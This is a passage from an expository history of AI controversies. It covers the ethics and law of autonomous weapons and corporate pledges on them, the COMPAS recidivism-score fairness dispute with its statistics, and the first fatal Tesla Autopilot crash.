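Diplomats took up the issue within months. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, submitted a report that called for national moratoria. In November the 117 states then party to the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, agreed to hold a meeting of experts (Human Rights Watch, *Shaking the Foundations*). It took place in Geneva in May 2014. Formal talks followed in 2017, but CCW members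 decide by consensus, so a few governments can block agreement. In November 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) was still asking governments to begin negotiating a treaty.

### Who would be responsible

Sparrow had made one of the most influential arguments against such weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this could be tried for a war crime. Sparrow considered who could be tried in the pilot's place when an AI controlled the aircraft.

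The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong people, and if it really makes its own choices, they could not have predicted this attack. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose its target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow held that people may fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Since nobody could fairly be held responsible for these deaths, he concluded that using the weapon would be wrong.

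The usual reply is that a commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will hit is already responsible, much like an officer who fires artillery blindly into a town. The United States takes this position in the UN talks, where it argues that accountability stays with commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

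That reply works well for a commander who ignored a known risk, but less well for one who relied on good test results and then saw the weapon do something nobody had foreseen. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a court might have no one to convict, and punishing the commander anyway would scapegoat someone who had acted carefully. Sparrow's argument therefore has little force against a weapon as predictable as the Harpy, and much more against one whose choices surprise its makers.

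The aftermath of Flight 655 and of the Tornado shootdown showed that human control does not guarantee accountability either. Armed forces often excuse a reasonable mistake made under pressure, so the gap Sparrow described already exists to some extent, and autonomous weapons would widen it.

### Whether a machine could obey the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't get angry or want revenge, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it could hold its fire until it was sure of the target. Arkin cited a U.S. Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants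 with dignity and respect.

He proposed software called an ethical governor, which would sit between the robot's planning software and its weapon. The governor would check each proposed attack against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, estimate the damage to civilians and block the attack if it broke a rule. The robot would also need an explicit order covering that kind of target.

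Arkin used the *Vincennes* as an example of the human error he hoped to avoid, since a computer would not distort data to fit an expectation of attack. The case partly supports him, because the Aegis data were correct. But the Patriot systems misclassified friendly aircraft, and neither fear nor anger caused those errors.

Sharkey objected that the governor would need information that no sensor could supply. A rule against attacking civilians is useful only if the robot can recognise a civilian. The law defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and lists no visible features that a programmer could code. Fighters may wear ordinary clothes, and a wounded soldier who can no longer fight is protected even in uniform. Attackers must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Sharkey thought commanders needed experience and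 an understanding of other people's intentions to make such judgments.

The disagreement is partly about when machines could do this. Arkin did not say that the machines of his time could, and he supported a moratorium until someone showed that machines could commit fewer violations than human troops. He did not ask for perfection. Nobody had run the comparison, which would require realistic trials in places where civilians and fighters mix.

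### Whether anyone may delegate the decision

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Asaro argued that people may not hand the authority to decide on a killing to an automated process, even if its sensors improve. He compared killing in war with a trial, where the accused has a right to have a person consider the case, even if a computer would reach the right verdict more often. In his view, a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified in the particular circumstances.

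But war seldom resembles a court trial. A gunner firing at a position several miles away knows nothing about the individuals there, and a crew with seconds to react can hardly deliberate. If an autonomous weapon did kill fewer bystanders, keeping a person in charge would lead to more deaths for the sake of a principle. Asaro could answer that the gunner's commander at least had the chance to think about the attack and call it off. Whether that chance is worth additional deaths is a moral question that field tests would not settle.

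### Whether existing law is enough

Several lawyers accepted that autonomous weapons could be dangerous but saw no need for a new treaty. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt distinguished weapons that are unlawful in every use from those that are unlawful only in some uses. A machine unable to tell a civilian from a soldier would be illegal to use in a city, but it might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert or warships far out at sea. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that joined it to check whether each new weapon is legal.

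Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), argued that autonomy would arrive in small steps. As a defensive system gets faster, its operator has less to do, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes a forbidden weapon. They expected the governments most tempted by such weapons to ignore a ban, and thought a ban could also rule out machines that would spare civilians.

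Schmitt's examples counter the claim that every autonomous weapon is illegal in itself, but they hold only if the user keeps the weapon in the desert. His position also relies on reviews that governments carry out themselves and seldom publish. The Pentagon has refused to discuss its reviews, even though the United States is more open than most military powers in that it has at least published its procedure.

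### The 2015 letter and "Slaughterbots"

In July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers among the first signatories, along with over 11,000 other people. Stop Killer Robots reported that 3,037 researchers had signed by the following January. Much of the press attention went to Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, none of whom was an AI researcher. Communications of the ACM reported that Walsh hoped the letter would "help move the UN talks along".

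The open letter described autonomous weapons as "feasible within years, not decades" (reprinted in EDGE3 Technologies, *EDGE3 Signs Open Letter from AI and Robotics Researchers*, 2015). Less than three years earlier, *Losing Humanity* had reported forecasts of 20 to 30 years. The signatories gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet set criteria. They did not count cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, for which people choose the targets. According to the Future of Life Institute (2015), the non-profit organisation that helped to arrange the letter, the signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This wording would not have covered defensive systems such as the Phalanx.

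The researchers' main fear was an arms race. They expected the weapons to become cheap, since building them takes no rare materials, and then to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. Sharkey, by contrast, doubted that the machines could tell whom to attack. A weapon that reliably killed its assigned targets would answer much of his objection, but it would also be ideal for an assassin. The progress Arkin hoped for would therefore make the researchers' worry more serious.

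Signatories compared themselves with the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons. Asaro, in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, made a comparison with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had issued their joint warning about nuclear weapons ten years after Hiroshima, whereas the AI researchers were trying to give theirs in advance.

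The campaigners had no real attack to show, so they made a film about a fictional one. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell released "Slaughterbots", which runs for about eight minutes, and showed it in Geneva during the first week of formal UN talks. An executive in the film demonstrates a palm-sized drone that finds a person by face recognition and fires a small explosive charge into the head. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the technology already exists and only needs to be combined and made smaller. The film spread quickly online, and "slaughterbots" became a common name for this whole category of weapons.

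Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, criticised the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He accepted that someone could build such a drone, but doubted that governments would mass-produce them as weapons of mass destruction and then let terrorists obtain them. He also thought someone would develop a defence, since something as simple as netting stops a small drone. Russell and his colleagues replied that manufacturers were already developing small armed drones and that nobody had demonstrated a good defence against very large numbers. Neither side could cite an attack of this kind. The film also assumed that face recognition would work almost perfectly on a moving crowd, shortly before researchers published evidence of its errors.

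### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The dispute at Google in 2018 concerned software that the Pentagon was already using. The Pentagon had set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, which was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. The software picked out objects, such as vehicles and people, and marked them for an analyst. According to Nautilus' *The Case Against an Autonomous Military* (2018), Colonel Drew Cukor, one of the project's leaders, expected an analyst to do "twice as much work, potentially three times as much". By December 2017 analysts were using the first algorithms in drone missions against the Islamic State group.

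Maven did not fire anything or decide whom to attack, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Google described its contribution as non-offensive, but more than 3,100 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw because it "should not be in the business of war". They argued that the military could easily use the software in attacks once it was delivered, whatever Google intended, and that the work would damage public trust in the company. They also wanted a policy against building any technology for warfare.

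This objection was broader than the one behind the campaign for a ban. A person could think that humans should make every decision to kill and still not want to help them find targets. Google also needed to keep its engineers, which gave the employees a form of influence that campaigners in Geneva lacked. About a dozen employees resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year.

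A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. The company pledged not to develop AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It would still work with armed forces on matters such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The "main purpose" wording was loose enough that it might well have allowed a tool for analysing video.

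In the *Nautilus* article, the physicist Sidney Perkowitz had predicted that other companies would step in if Google left. They did, with the data-analysis company Palantir taking a leading part, so the employees had changed what Google did but had not stopped the project.

The pledge lasted until February 2025, when Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that global competition over AI had grown and that democracies should lead its development. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security. Google had made the promise voluntarily, so no outsider could hold the company to it.

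The AI company Anthropic took a narrower version of the employees' position in early 2026. It rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, he refused because current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, an objection that would no longer apply if the models improved sufficiently.

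## Risk scores for criminal defendants, 2016

By 2016, many American courts were using software to estimate how likely defendants were to commit another crime. In May of that year, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of one such program, COMPAS, and concluded that it was biased against Black people. The company that made COMPAS analysed the same data and concluded that it was not. They used different definitions of fairness, and researchers soon proved that a score can rarely satisfy both.

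### What COMPAS measures

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, now trades as equivant. An official completes a 137-item questionnaire from the defendant's criminal record and an interview. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples of the items: whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail or prison, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None of the items is about race, though some answers may correlate with it.

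Most of these items do not affect the risk score. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the great majority are "needs factors", which help officials plan treatment, housing or job support. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that, according to the company's documentation, the general risk score combines the defendant's age, age at first arrest, criminal involvement, education and work, and drug use. Being young raises the score. Each component has a weight, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret.

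The program compares the raw result with those of a reference group and reports which tenth of the group it falls in, from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). A score of 8 means that the person's raw result is higher than those of about 70% of the reference group, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

Probation and parole departments first used tools like this to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. Courts later began using them in decisions about imprisonment. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) wrote that Wisconsin's corrections department adopted COMPAS in 2012 and attached the results to the reports that judges read before sentencing. Kentucky law required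 sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment of some kind.

### ProPublica's test in Broward County

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters checked the scores. They used Florida's open-records law to obtain scores for all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They then searched court, jail and prison records for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found an error in just under 4%.

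The reporters counted a defendant as a reoffender, or recidivist, if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. They left out traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances and arrests for missing a court date. They took the two-year period from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. According to the guide, supervising agencies paid more attention to medium and high scores than to low ones, so the reporters treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

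For their comparison of errors they used 7,214 people, most of them Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
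| Predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. After adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and later arrests, ProPublica found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher-risk score.

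A separate COMPAS scale predicts violent crime. Only 20% of the people it flagged went on to be arrested for a violent offence within two years, partly because the base rate was low, at about 11%.

### Northpointe's reply and the rejoinder

Northpointe published a 37-page critique. According to the summary in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored the different base rates. Northpointe instead looked at what happened to people with a given score. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a higher-risk score were arrested again, so a judge could draw nearly the same conclusion from such a score for a defendant of either race.

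In September 2016 Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the scores on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts, and his co-authors were criminal-justice researchers. They reanalysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data.

| COMPAS label | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
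|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group. COMPAS was close to calibrated. Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same label. If COMPAS had exaggerated Black defendants' risk, one would expect them to be rearrested less often.

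Flores and colleagues worried that ProPublica's article would discredit risk assessment in general just as politicians of both parties wanted to send fewer people to prison. They argued that judges and police might already be biased, and that a statistical tool could make the system fairer. They did not endorse COMPAS or the use of any score in sentencing.

The critics were right that ProPublica had made too much of one borderline result in a sample of more than 10,000 people, where even trivial differences often reach statistical significance. Their objection that the reporters had grouped medium scores with high ones was weaker. Northpointe made the same objection, and ProPublica answered that a stricter threshold made the disparity larger. When only scores of 8 or more counted as high risk, the false positive rate was 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

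Another objection was that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people on probation, whereas ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. The reporters had studied that group because the county used the score mainly for decisions about pretrial release. If the scales were unsuitable for such defendants, that was a more serious problem for Broward County than for ProPublica, because the county was using the score on people unlike those it was designed for. The Patriot missile system had similarly been designed for Europe but used in the Gulf.

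ProPublica had a weaker answer to the argument about base rates. It cited likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders with a higher-risk score by the share of non-reoffenders with one. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, so a higher-risk score was stronger evidence that a white defendant would reoffend. ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with such a score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one, but its own table contradicts this. The ratio measures how much a score should change a judge's initial estimate, which should be higher for Black defendants because their overall reoffending rate was higher.

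### An error in the shared data

Both sides relied on a dataset with a mistake in it. ProPublica had arrest records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow a person for two full years only if the county had scored that person by 1 April 2014. It correctly removed people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but it kept those who had been arrested again, which inflated the share of reoffenders.

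The dataset became a standard test case for research on algorithmic fairness, but the mistake went unreported for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the dates on which defendants had received their scores. After April 2014, the chart showed only people who had reoffended. He counted 998 people who should not have been in the dataset.

| | ProPublica's data | Barenstein's correction |
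|---|---|---|
| Base rate, all defendants | 45% | 36% |
| Base rate, Black defendants | 51% | 43% |
| Base rate, white defendants | 39% | 30% |
| Predictive value, Black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Predictive value, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 45% | 45% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23% | 23% |

The correction did not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, whom ProPublica had handled correctly. The false negative rates barely changed, because the extra reoffenders had much the same mix of scores as the others. The disparity ProPublica reported therefore remained after the correction. The predictive values changed more. In the corrected data, nearly half of the people with a higher-risk score had no new arrest within two years, and the difference between the two groups' predictive values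 grew from four percentage points to six.

### Why both sides' numbers can be right

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that a simple identity relates the two sides' figures. The identity is a rearrangement of the formula for predictive value and can be derived by counting people.

Take a group of *N* defendants with base rate *b*. The number who reoffend is *N* × *b*. The score flags all of them except the share it misses, so the number of correct flags is

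*N* × *b* × (1 − FNR).

Let PV be the predictive value. For every correct flag there are (1 − PV)/PV wrong ones. With a predictive value of 60%, for example, 40 flags are wrong for every 60 that are right. The number of wrong flags is therefore

*N* × *b* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PV)/PV.

The false positive rate is this number divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, *N* × (1 − *b*). The *N* cancels, leaving

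FPR = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − PV)/PV × (1 − FNR).

Putting ProPublica's original figures into the identity gives the following.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| *b*/(1 − *b*) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PV)/PV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| False positive rate (the product) | 0.448 | 0.235 |

Suppose Northpointe had made the predictive value 60% and the false negative rate 35% in both groups. The false positive rate would then be 46% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. This gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates, and the company could not remove it without making one of the other two figures unequal.

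ProPublica had measured how often defendants who did not reoffend were rated high risk, which matters to a defendant who will not reoffend. Northpointe had measured how often defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend, which matters to a judge considering a high score. When groups reoffend at different rates, both measures can be equal across the groups only if the false negative rates differ by a specific amount.

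Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level, at the same predictive value, would mean failing to flag about 70% of Black reoffenders. A court could instead bring the error rates closer together by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, but then two people with the same score would be treated differently because of their race.

The gap matters most if a higher score brings a harsher penalty. If a rule added 12 months in custody for everyone scored as higher risk, then among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of 5.4 extra months and white defendants 2.8. If the score instead led to drug treatment or help with finding work, many of those wrongly flagged might welcome it.

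### The theorem and its two exceptions

Chouldechova's identity applies to a score that a court cuts at a threshold. A result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, covers scores that give each person a probability. They set three conditions for treating two groups fairly:

- The score is calibrated within each group. Of the people given a 30% risk, 30% reoffend.
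- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that no method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

The reason takes only a few lines. If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of the people who do not reoffend and *y* the average of those who do. Then

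(1 − *b*) × *x* + *b* × *y* = *b*,

which rearranges to

*x*/(1 − *y*) = *b*/(1 − *b*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which makes the left-hand side undefined. In that case everyone who will reoffend has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0%.

Neither exception helps a court much. Nobody can predict crime perfectly, and with equal base rates, a court could satisfy all three conditions by giving every defendant the same score but would learn nothing about any of them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the exceptions, so allowing small errors does not remove the conflict.

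The theorem applies to judges who estimate risk by instinct as well as to software, so it is not an argument against algorithms in particular. Nobody could see the conflict in a judge's estimates, though, unless the judge wrote them down. The theorem also does not justify every disparity, because a poor score can have much larger gaps than the base rates require. Researchers who later tested face recognition, hiring and health-care software found some errors that better data could reduce.

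### What the mathematics leaves undecided

Everyone in the dispute counted arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If officers catch offenders in one group more often than in another, part of the difference in the groups' base rates comes from policing.

Suppose 60% of both Black and white defendants in Broward County committed another crime, but police arrested 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones. The recorded reoffending rates would be about 52% and 40%, close to those in ProPublica's data. A score could be perfectly calibrated to those arrests and still overstate Black defendants' risk of reoffending relative to white defendants'. Flores and colleagues acknowledged that the recorded difference reflects the justice system as well as defendants' behaviour. The Broward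 data cannot show how much each contributed, and neither could more records of the same kind.

Someone must also decide how bad each mistake is. Releasing a person who goes on to commit a robbery harms the victim, and a person who is detained but would have done nothing can lose a job or a home. Chouldechova mentions estimates that put the harm of a missed reoffender at 2.6 to more than 15 times that of a false alarm. A court that wanted to minimise total harm would flag anyone whose chance of reoffending exceeded 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is that ratio. The threshold is 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and about 6% at a ratio of 15. At the higher ratio the court would flag nearly everyone, since even Broward's low scorers had a new-arrest rate of 24% in the corrected data.

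A comparison of error rates also cannot establish whether a court should use a score at all. One may think it wrong to lengthen a defendant's sentence for a crime the defendant has not committed, even if the forecast is accurate. Supporters reply that judges already make such forecasts, usually without recording them. Part of the argument is therefore about whether the software predicts better than people do, which is an empirical question.

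### Untrained people and simple formulas

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with members of the public. They paid 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to each read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants. Each description gave the person's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. The participants guessed whether the person would reoffend within two years, and learned after each guess whether they were right.

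The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65% of the time. Guessing that nobody in the sample would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of past convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS. The company disputed their claim that its model has 137 inputs, since most of the questionnaire is not used to calculate the risk score. The correction is fair, but it does not affect the comparison of results.

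Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for people and 65% for COMPAS. They then made the task more like a judge's. Courts rarely find out soon whether a forecast was right, and the crimes they fear most are less common than arrests of any kind. When participants received no feedback and predicted violent crime, which 11% of the defendants went on to commit, their accuracy fell to 60%, compared with 89% for COMPAS.

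A rule that flagged nobody would have scored 89% too, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and formulas ranked defendants by risk. They used a southwestern state's data on the LSI-R, an older tool that had served as a starting point for COMPAS, and gave participants fuller descriptions of the defendants. The half that people considered riskiest included 58% of the defendants who later returned to prison. The LSI-R's riskiest half included 74%, and a standard statistical model's included 80%.

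The software therefore seems to predict better than people when outcomes are rare and people get no feedback on their forecasts. Neither experiment tested judges, whose professional experience and in-person contact with defendants could make their predictions better or worse. The results also don't show that COMPAS predicts better than a simpler formula. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, found that logistic regression, a long-established method that adds up weighted factors, predicted reoffending about as well as more complex techniques.

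### Secrecy as the larger fault

If a simple formula does as well as a secret one, there seems to be little reason for a court to accept the secret one. Rudin and colleagues argued that researchers had spent too much effort on competing definitions of fairness and too little on secrecy. Nobody outside the company could check a particular defendant's COMPAS score, and a typing error in a long questionnaire could go unnoticed. Rudin's team found people in the Broward data with long criminal histories and low scores, but could not tell whether the cause was a mistake in the records, a mistake in the calculation or the formula working as intended.

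They also tried to reconstruct part of the formula. According to Northpointe's documentation, each extra year of age lowered the raw score by a fixed amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age, mostly from people with no earlier record, should have formed a straight line when plotted against age. Instead, they fell steeply for people in their twenties and more gently after that.

Rudin and colleagues concluded that ProPublica's adjustment for age was faulty and that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race after accounting for the nonlinear relationship between age and score. They describe ProPublica's model as assuming that relationship was linear, but the published model sorts people into three age bands. The middle band ran from 25 to 45, however, so if the Black defendants in it were younger on average, an effect of age could still have appeared as an effect of race. The researchers'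 reconstruction of the COMPAS formula is partly guesswork because they lacked many of the questionnaire answers, and publishing the formula would have settled the matter.

The theorem also applies to open models. Rudin and colleagues showed that a model using only age, which anyone can understand, was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. Openness does give defendants a chance to find errors in their scores and the public a chance to argue about the right rule. The usual defence of trade secrets is that companies need them to recover the cost of research. This argument has some force when the research produces a better product, but less when academics can supply an equally accurate formula for free.

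### *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the secrecy question on 13 July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica's article. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

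The report containing the scores included a warning that officials should not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He was sentenced to six years in prison followed by five years under supervision.

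Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process because he could not test the accuracy of a secret formula, the score described a group rather than him, and the program took his sex into account. An expert witness for the defence pointed out that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The court upheld the sentence. Bradley reasoned that Loomis could see the scores and check the 21 answers about his record listed in the report, such as his 12 previous arrests. This addresses only part of his complaint, because he could correct a wrong number of arrests but could not find out how much the number had raised his score or whether the formula weighted it sensibly.

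The court did bar judges from using the COMPAS score to set the severity of a sentence or to decide whether to imprison someone, and from making it the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision in the community. Each report must also warn judges that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities, and that the tool's owners must keep updating it as populations change. The court cited ProPublica's study and noted Northpointe's denial, but said it was in no position to judge the research.

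These limits are hard to enforce. A judge can nearly always name other reasons for a sentence, and the judge in this case later said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Judges learn from the warnings that a score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction, so even a conscientious judge cannot correct for the error. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

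### Risk scores since 2016

The justice system kept using risk scores after the controversy. In 2018 Congress passed the First Step Act, a prison reform that relies on a risk assessment of each federal prisoner. But in November 2020 California voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. Scientific American reported the same year that courts were still adopting the tools despite doubts about their accuracy and fairness.

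*Algorithmic fairness*, a more recent paper on regulation, likewise states that judges and parole boards have relied increasingly on risk scores over the past decade, and that defendants with high scores lose the chance of a lighter sentence or early release. This statement does not measure the increase. A judge who follows every score and one who merely receives them would both count as users, though the effect on defendants would be very different.

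Legal scholars still disagree about what Dressel and Farid's experiment means for the courtroom. If ordinary people can predict risk as well as a formula, a court might exclude expert evidence about it as unnecessary. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* rejects that conclusion. People tend to assume that someone who was recently violent will probably be violent again, although most such people are not, and the paper argues that a valid score can correct this mistake. On this view, a good risk score would mainly benefit defendants whose risk a judge would otherwise have overestimated.

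## The first deaths involving driver assistance and self-driving software, 2016 to 2019

On 7 May 2016, about two weeks before ProPublica published its article on COMPAS, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla ran under a truck's trailer while its Autopilot software was steering. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Five days later, Walter Huang died in a crash in his Tesla in California.

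Brown and Huang were using driver assistance, so each was responsible for watching the road. Uber's car had an automated system meant to do all the driving on a mapped route, and a paid operator to supervise it. In all three crashes, the software failed to respond properly to what was ahead, and the person in the driver's seat did not intervene in time. Much of the evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

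### Joshua Brown and the crossing truck

Autopilot's cruise control held a chosen speed and slowed for vehicles ahead, and its Autosteer feature kept the car in its lane. Brown was travelling at 74 miles per hour when an oncoming truck turned left across his side of a divided highway. Neither he nor the software braked, and the car hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which tore off the roof. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash.

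Tesla had designed the car's emergency braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane, not vehicles crossing the road. The car's records contain no sign that the software identified the truck. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, surveyed a dozen companies, and none reported emergency braking designed for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year.

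Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autosteer only on highways with entry and exit ramps, where no traffic crosses. The software worked on any road with adequate lane markings, including the one Brown was on, which had junctions and private driveways. The car identified the type of road and used this information to limit its speed, but Tesla did not make it enforce the operational design domain described in the manual.

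Tesla also used a proxy for attention, measuring with a sensor whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the sensor detected Brown's hands for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. The car displayed a warning seven times and went on to sound a chime six times, but Brown always touched the wheel soon enough to keep the system running. The NTSB considered this a poor way to measure attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

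The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot's design contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for so long. Investigators could not establish why Brown was inattentive. They found that the truck driver had used marijuana, but could not tell whether it had impaired him.

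NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. The agencies largely agreed about what had happened, but NHTSA had asked whether the systems performed as designed, while the NTSB also asked whether the design suited the people using it. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said Autopilot had "worked as designed" but gave the driver "far too much leeway" to stop paying attention, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). The inquiry into Iran Air Flight 655 had similarly found that Aegis worked as designed.

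Fortune (2017) reported Tesla's reply that it would continue to tell customers that Autopilot was not fully self-driving and that they had to stay attentive. In 2016 the company had said that this was the first known death in about 130 million miles on Autopilot, compared with one in every 94 million miles for all American vehicles. One death is too few to support that comparison. If deaths happen at random at a steady rate, a single death in 130 million miles is compatible with a true rate between one in 23 million miles and one in 5 billion (at the 95% confidence level). Tesla's customers also drove fairly new, expensive cars and were supposed to use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

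### Walter Huang and the highway divider

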